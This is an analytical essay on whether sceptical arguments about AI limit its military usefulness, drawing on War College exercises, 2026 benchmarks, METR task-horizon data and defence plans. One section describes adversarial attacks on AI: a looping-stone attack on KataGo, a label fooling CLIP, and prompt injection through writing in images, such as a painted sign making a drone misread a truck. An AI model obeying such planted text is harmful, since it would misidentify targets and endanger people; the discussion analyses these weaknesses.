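An exercise at the US Army War College came close to testing this. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe how Army strategists on a basic course worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack on 1 July 2025. The students used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their final policy was much less aggressive than the system's first recommendation. But neither the students' reasoning nor the system's output covered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention.

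Wilcox and Metcalf call this a failure of abductive logic and attribute it to the design of such models. The exercise is too weak to support that conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too, and they presumably have whatever reasoning humans have. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it dropped out of the news. He had seen a pattern across many classes, which is induction. A lack of data doesn't explain the model's omission either, since its training text must have contained a great deal about China and Taiwan. A better test would give several models and several groups of officers the same scenarios, each with an important consideration left out, and count how often each model and group raised it unprompted.

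A second exercise, on 18 July, exposed a more immediate danger. A team in a war game set in the Pacific asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Psychologists call the tendency to stick to a first suggestion "anchoring" and excessive trust in a machine "automation bias". Neither depends on whether machines can reason abductively. A somewhat better model might even make matters worse, because its users would check it less often.

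In work with the staff of US Army Northern Command, the models showed more ordinary faults. They calculated unreliably, reasoned poorly about geography and lost track of material that no longer fitted in their working memory. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has already advanced, and they describe the evidence from both July exercises as anecdotal. GPT-4o was more than a year old at the time, and two exercises with one system are weak evidence about its successors.

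They conclude that AI should support what the US Army calls the science of control, meaning the procedures and information systems a headquarters uses, and that the art of command should stay with people. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, a podcast from the same college, they add that machines may hurry people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous. Some armies already use language models for control. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that soldiers in Ukraine type questions into a phone app, and a language model selects current battlefield information to send them.

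### How good are commanders?

Gerras and Hill (2024), colleagues of Wilcox and Metcalf at the War College, reject the idea that human intuition is a safe advantage. *Meat Versus Machines* starts from the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts such as firefighters. An experienced officer arriving at a fire recalls a similar one, checks whether what worked then would work now, and moves on to another option if it wouldn't. This method is quick and often very effective.

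But other research found experts doing badly. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas did as well or better. Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, attributed the difference to the conditions in which people learn. Experts develop reliable intuition if their environment is regular, they can practise repeatedly and they soon find out whether they were right. Gerras and Hill point out that war rarely meets any of these conditions. Many officers command in only one war, the results of their decisions are hard to untangle, and the worst mistakes kill people who might have learned from them.

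This is a good reply to anyone who compares a real machine with an ideal general. The Ottoman commanders at Gallipoli had every human faculty and still let the Allies escape. The argument is weaker as evidence that machines would do better, because the same conditions cause problems for them too. Meehl's formulas relied on records of many similar cases, which wars don't provide. Gerras and Hill answer that newer systems can learn a task from a few examples, or none. But these systems can do this only after training on enormous amounts of other material, and nobody knows how much of that training carries over to a new kind of war. A machine can also fight millions of simulated battles and survive its errors, but it will learn from the simulator's inaccuracies too.

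Gerras and Hill want the armed forces to treat the superiority of human judgement as a theory to test, though they don't claim that machines are bound to surpass it. They worry that a country that takes this superiority for granted will never build the systems that could disprove it.

### The obstacle may lie in war itself

Jon Lindsay, whose doubts about the dogfight Hunter and Bowen cite, attributes the difficulty to the conditions of war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds because peaceful commerce suits it. Companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems, and laws that keep the parties more or less predictable. Wars are rare, information in them is unreliable, and the enemy breaks the rules on purpose. AI's success at recommending films is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed in war, even if machines could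 in principle think as well as people.

His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Its designers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change when it attacked, and they could never test the whole system realistically. Armed forces usually repair faulty software in the field. Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

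Parnas was discussing programs that people wrote line by line, but his objection applies at least as strongly to networks whose makers don't fully understand how they work. The strength of the objection depends on the task, though. In a long war, an army can collect drone footage every day, retrain its software and correct it between attacks, so some of the conditions Lindsay associates with commerce can arise at the front. Those conditions are least likely in the first hours of a war between great powers, when human commanders would have no relevant experience either.

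Lindsay and Goldfarb therefore expect AI to complement people instead of replacing them. In Georgia Tech's account of their research, Lindsay says that machines predict well but depend on data and judgement, while the hardest problems in war are "information and strategy". If machines make prediction easy, officers who can decide what to predict and how to act on the prediction become more valuable. Lindsay also expects armed forces to add procedures to make their automated systems work, and warns that the complexity could become unmanageable. An army that buys AI to shrink its headquarters may need more staff to prepare the data, check the results and repair the connections between systems.

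## What machine performance up to late 2026 shows

Most of the sceptics' arguments lead to predictions about what machines will do, and by late 2026 researchers had run tests that bear on several of them. Carchidi, who does not endorse Bishop's argument, writes that if it were right, AI systems would stay confined to their training data, never carry knowledge freely from one field to another, and always make gross errors. One clear success would refute either of the first two predictions, because each is that machines will never do something. The third is harder to test, because a machine that has made no gross errors so far may still make one later.

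### Games without instructions

The closest thing to a direct test of how machines handle novelty is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program playing one of these games receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. It gets no rules, no list of objects and no stated goal. It has to act, see what changes, work out how the game operates and what counts as winning, and plan its moves. In one game, the player has to discover that it is in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

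According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A program scores 100% if it completes every level within that baseline, so one that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves scores low. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

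Scores rose quickly during 2026. They also depended heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game.

| Month | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
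| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is deliberately plain and treats every company's model alike. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. When OpenAI examined Sol's poor results in July, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest actions once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above Astra's best result in the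 Standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many outlets, including TNW itself, did. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But a navy would buy a whole system with its memory included, so the higher score is the better guide to what engineers can build. Given the gap between the scores, a ministry needs to test the exact configuration it will use, since a change in how a system stores its notes can matter more than the choice of model.

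With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more trial and error than people, even in games they solved. The claim that AI systems are confined to their training examples is therefore false if taken literally. They may still be confined to familiar types of problem, because companies can practise on the 25 public games and on similar games of their own, so the result shows only that a system can handle new games of a familiar type. The games also have no enemy who changes the rules partway through. ARC Prize itself notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

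### A mathematical result and a robot

Research mathematics offers a different test of novelty, because nobody can copy the solution to an open problem from a textbook. OpenAI states in its July article that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about graphs, or sets of points joined by lines. The conjecture is that in any graph that stays connected whichever single line is removed, one can choose a set of closed loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. The edges of a cube form such a graph, and the outlines of its six faces are the loops, since every edge borders two faces. Since the 1970s, mathematicians had been looking for a proof that covers every such graph.

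OpenAI mentions the result in one sentence of an article about game scores, and does not report there that mathematicians outside the company have checked it. Until specialists do, a planner should treat it as a company's claim. Others can settle the claim by going through the proof line by line, without trusting whoever produced it. If the solution holds, the objection that it recombines known techniques would also apply to most proofs by people.

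Evidence about transfer between fields is harder to find. Transfer means that what a system learned in one field helps it in another where it had little or no training. Breadth alone does not show this, because a model that writes software, translates Korean and plays chess may have had separate training in all three.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% and the previous Fable model 27.6%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's statement that the new model also beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and improved even on robotics tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained".

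The word "explicitly" does not rule out a lot of related training, and the result is the company's own account of its product in a simulator. Even so, if a general model can outperform specialised ones at moving a robot's arms, it is harder to argue that knowledge never crosses from one domain to another. Bishop wrote that machines would not transfer knowledge "seamlessly". On a strict reading, 64.9% is not seamless, but people do not meet that standard either, since a good chess player still needs years of training to become a surgeon.

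### Can the scores be trusted?

Landgrebe and Smith respond to this kind of evidence by criticizing the benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve a problem, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes the project's own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, the best systems' reported scores were near 80%.

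In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on the subset. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests contamination, meaning that the test material was in the training data.

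Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct code make it look less capable. The 59.4% figure covers only the problems that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had trouble with them. The roughly 82 faulty problems make up about a sixth of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and there may be others among the unaudited problems.

Landgrebe and Smith have other evidence of contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on the Verified set. The newer test uses private code that models are unlikely to have seen, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, which accounts for some of the gap. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in each multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could fill it in, which is difficult without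 having seen the test. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects all forms of contamination.

They connect these cases with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. A company that wants a high score can train its model for the test or publish only its best result. They add that a fixed set of problems cannot show how a distribution shift would affect a model's performance.

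This objection is much weaker for ARC-AGI-3 than for old public tests, where it is strong. A model cannot have memorized the solution to a game it has never seen, and ARC Prize ran the September tests itself on games outside the public set. The objection applies more to the 99% score that Zeng and colleagues report, because they tested their own system on the public games. Goodhart's law may affect both results, since every large AI company now knows what an ARC-AGI-3 game looks like and could train for it.

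Landgrebe and Smith write that it would be a mistake to think the benchmark evidence vindicates their thesis, because a faulty test cannot show either that an ability is present or that it is absent. They also accept that models achieve measurable but more modest results on tests designed to resist contamination. They expect machines to fail on fresh material that keeps changing. ARC-AGI-3 meets part of that description, and the best score in the Standard harness rose from under 1% to 62.7% within six months. They could reply that its games are too tidy to count, but then they ought to say in advance which test would count.

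### How long a task, and how often it succeeds

A planner needs to know how often a system succeeds as well as whether it can succeed at all. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

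METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers put β at about 0.8, which would give a horizon of less than 4 minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. Nobody should rely on the exact values of a fitted curve that far out, but the horizon clearly shrinks as the required success rate rises. Armed forces usually need a success rate much higher than 50%, so a model that seems able to do an afternoon's work may be dependable enough for them only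 on very short jobs.

Horizons have grown very fast since then. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in METR's tests, and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours according to the writer Ramez Naam. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. To find the point where success drops to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly all the tasks, the result depends on a few very long ones, and replacing a handful can change it by hours. The choice of tasks also affects results for older models. When METR revised its set in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

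In November 2026 METR published its attempt to deal with this, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Progress on some abilities still followed an exponential curve. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics but rarely can for a commander's decisions.

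Figures from real work are lower than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision, complete research jobs inside the company:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible instructions. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times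 generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

These results support the sceptics' view that reliability is low now, but not that it will "always" be low, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months. However, OpenAI measured those rates itself, and a rate that doubles from 23% may still never approach 99%.

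### What became of three famous failures

In Military Strategy Magazine, Carchidi cited three failures as evidence that AI systems do not understand the world. An amateur beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by building a large loop of stones while playing decoy moves in a corner of the board. CLIP, an image recogniser from OpenAI, classified an apple as an iPod because it had a label reading "iPod" stuck on it. Marines turned somersaults and hid under cardboard boxes to get past a sensor that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had designed to detect people.

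KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions with such loops. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attack, but none stopped new attacks that the researchers trained against the improved programs.

CLIP made this mistake because it learned to match pictures with their captions, and writing in a picture is usually a good clue to the caption. Newer models can generally describe both the apple and the label, but they may also follow instructions written in a picture, a related weakness that security researchers call prompt injection. The battlefield equivalent of the apple's label might be a sign painted to make a drone identify a truck as an ambulance.

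Carchidi does not give an error rate for the marines' sensor or say whether anyone tested it again. Engineers could easily add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next group of marines would try something else. If the sensor followed the same pattern as KataGo, each repair would block the last trick and the enemy would look for another.

The sceptics' prediction that has held up best is that systems that do well in ordinary use will still make gross mistakes when someone sets out to cause them. People fall for camouflage and decoys too, but two sentries won't necessarily make the same mistake. Every copy of a program has the same flaw, so an enemy who finds it can use it against the whole fleet until engineers send out a fix.

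### Tests of military systems

Armed forces publish much less than AI companies do, and their results are often several years old when they appear. The best documented results concern air combat. In the simulated dogfights of August 2020, the program that beat a human F-16 pilot five times out of five had exact data on its opponent's position at every moment, which no pilot has. DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to real aircraft. In April 2024 they announced that AI software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of software during the testing. The X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not say which side won.

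So a machine can fly a fighter in close combat, at least under test rules and against a single, already identified opponent. Machines have done less well at recognising targets. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program that learned to find a single missile from a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence suggested it would be right 90% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. Landgrebe and Smith would expect such results from a distribution shift. Both systems are older than the models of 2026, and these figures don't show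 how well a newer system would do under the same conditions.

In Ukraine, drones have benefited from a much more modest use of AI. A pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her figures are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled test. The software doesn't have to judge what the target is, because the pilot has already done so, and it has to steer correctly for only a few seconds.

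### What a test can decide

One success is enough to refute the claim that no machine will ever do a certain task, but no number of failures can prove the claim, because the next machine may succeed. A success on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore refute the claim that AI systems cannot learn an unfamiliar game, while Maven's trouble with snow cannot show that machines will never recognise tanks in winter.

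The prediction that machines will always make gross errors is different, because no finite test can rule it out. A test can only limit how frequent the errors are. If a system gets through n independent trials without a gross error, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below roughly

3 / n

To show that a machine makes gross errors on fewer than one patrol in a thousand, a navy would need about 3,000 trial patrols without one. Even that result would apply only if the trials resembled later patrols, and an enemy will try to make sure they do not. Trials therefore cannot refute a sceptic who says that machines will always make some gross errors. The navy needs to know whether the machine makes them less often than its crews do, and it can measure both rates.

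Neither success nor failure settles whether machines understand anything. Someone who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument can grant a machine a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still deny that it understands the games. Mistakes don't prove a lack of understanding either. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored below 50% on the public games, and nobody concludes that the testers understood nothing about them.

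## What would change for armed forces if the sceptics are right

If machines can never match human intelligence, some military plans for AI will fail and others will carry on much as before. The outcome depends on what each plan needs a machine to do. Most plans need one of four things:

- A supervised task: the machine does one well-defined job, and a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. Software that picks out possible patrol boats in satellite pictures for an analyst works this way.
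- Independent action: the machine decides and acts with nobody watching, while an enemy tries to deceive or destroy it. An uncrewed submarine on patrol has to do this, because radio hardly penetrates seawater.
- Transfer: a system uses what it learned in one kind of work to do a very different kind with little new training, as when an officer who has run convoys takes charge of evacuating a city.
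- Ability beyond the human: machines do research, planning and strategy better or much faster than any human staff.

### Which claims defeat which plans

The table shows what each of the main sceptical claims would do to each kind of plan if the claim were true.

| Claim | Supervised task | Independent action | Transfer | Beyond the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines never understand (Searle) | Unaffected | Possible, but needs more testing | Possible | Possible |
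| Only understanding prevents gross errors (Bishop) | Mostly unaffected | Defeated in open-ended settings | Defeated | Defeated |
| Mathematical insight exceeds any program (Penrose) | Unaffected | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Defeated in parts of mathematics |
| Learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | Mostly unaffected | Depends on the task | Defeated if it relies on learning | Defeated if it relies on learning |
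| Nobody can model open-ended situations (Landgrebe and Smith) | Unaffected | Defeated in open-ended settings | Defeated | Defeated |
| Present methods cannot think of new explanations (Larson) | Unaffected | Delayed where the machine must guess intentions | Delayed | Delayed |
| Too late, too costly or too unreliable | Sometimes defeated | Often defeated | Often defeated | Often defeated |

Software would still be useful for supervised tasks even if nearly all the sceptics' arguments were right, because a person catches many of the errors. Suppose 50 of 10,000 satellite pictures show an enemy patrol boat. The software flags 200 pictures and is right about 45 of them. The analyst looks at 200 pictures instead of 10,000, throws out 155 false alarms and never sees the five boats the software missed. The navy gains if a tired analyst going through all 10,000 would have missed more than five,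 whether or not the software understands what a boat is. But a drone that attacked everything the software flagged would hit 155 things that were not patrol boats.

Van Rooij's theorem matters little for the analyst's software, which has to produce a useful shortlist but doesn't have to match human vision in every situation. Unreliability is a more serious problem, because the analyst may do better without software whose accuracy collapses in snow, as Maven's reportedly did.

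### Plans that keep a person in charge

Much of what armed forces already do with AI is supervised. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Pentagon's rules for responsible use, describes Maven as a system that directs analysts to unusual activity in pictures and video. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, some of them more ambitious than Maven. Those GAO examined include automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

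A plan is supervised only if somebody actually checks the machine. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed ten officials who were each building an AI weapon or tool. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, as the Pentagon's guidelines encourage. Some projects were at an early stage, so the officials may not have decided yet. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

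Japan's plan to replace helicopters with drones could work even if most of the sceptics' claims are true. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Japan announced in February 2023 that it would replace its attack and observation helicopters, which it called obsolete, with uncrewed systems and need 1,000 fewer people as a result. A drone that a pilot flies by radio from the ground needs no artificial intelligence in the usual sense. The sceptics' claims would matter only if an enemy jammed the radio and Japan expected the drones to then choose targets by themselves. Even then, it might be enough to use software that steers the drone towards a target the pilot has already picked, as Ukrainian drones do.

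American uncrewed combat aircraft could operate under a pilot's supervision or independently. In 2023 the US Air Force was considering a fleet of 1,000 drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, and two competing prototypes made their first flights in 2025. While a pilot nearby can tell the drone what to attack, the software mainly has to fly well, and the X-62A tests suggest that it can. But if the link fails, or if the Air Force later sends the drones out without a crewed fighter, the software has to judge what an unfamiliar aircraft intends. Landgrebe and Smith say no machine will be able to do that in open-ended conditions. If they are right, the Air Force can still use the drones, but it will need pilots to fly with them and supervise them.

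### Plans for machines that act alone

The German navy is more exposed. In April 2023 it published objectives for "2035 and beyond" that call for the comprehensive use of uncrewed systems and AI in surface and underwater warfare and for surveillance. A sailor ashore can supervise surveillance by checking suspicious contacts, but underwater warfare is often impossible to supervise because a submerged vehicle that surfaces to receive instructions gives away its position. The navy also has little time. A German programme that took as long as the average major American one would have had to start in 2023 to be ready by 2035.

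General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, made a broader forecast in June 2023. He said that about a third of the advanced industrial militaries would probably be robotic in 10 to 15 years, that is, between 2033 and 2038. It is too early to judge the forecast, and it will be hard to judge even then, because a third could refer to vehicles, units or combat power, and "robotic" could include drones that people fly by remote control. If it does, Milley could be right even if every sceptic is right too. In that case, an army that took him to mean machines fighting without supervision, and cut its infantry to match, would be dangerously short of infantry.

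The Pentagon has committed itself further since then. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, states in its January 2026 AI strategy that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". The strategy presents as fact the kind of assumption that Carchidi wants strategists to examine. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced a new command for autonomous weapons, including drones.

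The department is also making it harder to find out whether the assumption is true. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth listed test and evaluation, along with rules on contracting and data sharing, among the "barriers" he was "blowing up". Some tests no doubt waste time, but the department can learn how often a weapon that acts alone makes mistakes only by testing it or using it in war, because no analyst is there to catch them. Six of GAO's ten officials said their teams had already identified risks in using their systems in operations.

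### Plans that count on general ability

Few governments have publicly made particular units or ships dependent on machines that transfer knowledge freely or surpass people in general. But governments do spend money and officials' time on the possibility. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, backed by the Chinese state, set out in late 2020 to build systems that learn from small amounts of data and emulate human cognitive abilities. Its director, Zhu Song-Chun, has called AGI the "global strategic high ground" of technology and industry. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, the institute will never build AGI, though it could still produce useful software.

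The American equivalent is the committee that Congress ordered in December 2025. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) would have named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but the final law calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the Pentagon had to establish it by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff share the chair, and the members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. They must meet at least every three months and do the following:

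- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist;
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI and over what period, including chips modelled on the brain and ideas from cognitive science;
- develop ways to counter adversaries' use of advanced AI;
- work out how advanced AI would affect commanders, how people could override it, and what money, staff and infrastructure it would need.

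Congress has asked the committee to analyse technologies that "could enable" AGI, without telling it to assume that AGI is coming. The committee could answer that none of them will do so within any period that matters to the Pentagon. But the law doesn't require the committee to say what the Pentagon should do in that case, and most of its other duties concern systems more advanced than today's. Part of the committee's report to Congress must be public, and the committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

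Some members of Congress want the department to do more. In a March letter, Senator Jim Banks reminded Hegseth of the committee's importance in competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). In June, an amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the department. If AGI is impossible, the direct cost of such bodies is small, since nobody has scrapped any ships because of them.

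### A hundred years of research in ten

AI that surpasses human ability could upset military plans that have nothing to do with AI. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a hundred years of progress at the old pace, reaching the point planners had expected in 2130.

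A missile submarine is useful because nobody can find it. An enemy who destroys a country's airfields and missile silos in a surprise attack still has to fear the missiles at sea. Strategists call this ability to hit back a second-strike capability, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines for it. The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In the scenario, before the last of them made its first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level the navy had expected it to reach by the end of the class's service life.

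Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. They acknowledge that scientists disagree deeply about how much AI will speed up research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that AI might even slow science down, because better predictions from a wrong theory could keep researchers attached to it for longer. Microsoft's chief executive, by contrast, hopes to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25.

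Submarines could become easier to detect even if the sceptics are right. Speeding up a whole field tenfold would probably require machines that can do nearly everything a scientist does, but a single discovery might not. Pruet and colleagues mention the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, and those sensors might detect a submarine's steel hull. AI has shown some promise in this search, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Finding the right material is a bounded task, and chemists could check a program's result.

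Faster thinking also has limits that don't depend on whether AGI is possible. Researchers with ten times as many ideas still need ships, sensors and months at sea to test them. And a hundred years of research might show that no sensor can pick out a quiet submarine from ocean noise at any useful distance.

### When belief is enough

Armed forces may have to respond to an AI capability that doesn't exist and never will. Geist and Lohn (2018) drew this conclusion in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* from three workshops RAND held with AI researchers and nuclear experts in 2017. They argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do.

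The 2018 RAND paper "How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?" sorts expert opinions into three groups. "Complacents" thought that the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance, such as telling real missile launchers from decoys, would still be too hard for AI in 2040. "Alarmists" thought that AI might manage these tasks, or that rivals would believe it could, and that either would be dangerous. "Subversionists" expected an enemy to fool the machines. The complacents are closest to the sceptics. Even if they are right about the technology, the alarmists could still be right about the danger, because rivals might wrongly believe that AI can do these tasks.

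Geist and Lohn use missile launchers that move by road or rail to show the difference between finding a target and destroying it. Even if AI worked perfectly and found a launcher at the moment the attacker fired, it couldn't remove the missile's flight time, and the launcher could move before the missile arrived. During a ten-minute flight, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could get up to 6.7 km away, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres in open country. In RAND's model, an attacker would need three of the most powerful American submarine-launched warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher after a ten-minute flight, or five of a smaller type. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough, but only if the attacker fired them from nearby.

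A state whose launchers are at risk may not find this reassuring, because it doesn't know how good its rival's system is or where all the rival's weapons are. If it guesses wrong, it could lose its missiles. Geist and Lohn therefore think a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works fully.

Russia may have changed its nuclear forces because it feared a capability that the United States did not yet have. It once planned to rely on mobile missiles and give up large missiles in silos, whose locations an attacker can know in advance. Geist and Lohn say that Russian leaders seem to have changed course partly because they feared that the United States would learn to track the mobile missiles. Russia invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which probably has to be launched before incoming warheads land, so its leaders are under pressure to fire on a warning that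 may be false. The evidence comes largely from debates in the Russian military press, and Russia had other worries, including American missile defences, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to fear of AI.

### A state that fears for its submarines

False beliefs form even more easily about submarines, because their owners have so few ways to check whether a rival can find them. A hypothetical state has four missile submarines at sea, and a richer rival boasts of an AI system for finding them. The system doesn't work and never will, but the state's leaders don't know this and put the chance that it works at 30%.

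Their first thought might be to build more submarines. That would help if the rival had to find each one by separate luck. With a 30% chance of losing each, the chance of losing all four would be

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

But the leaders fear a method that finds every submarine. If it exists, they would lose a fifth submarine along with the other four, so they still put the chance of losing the whole force at 30%, however many they build.

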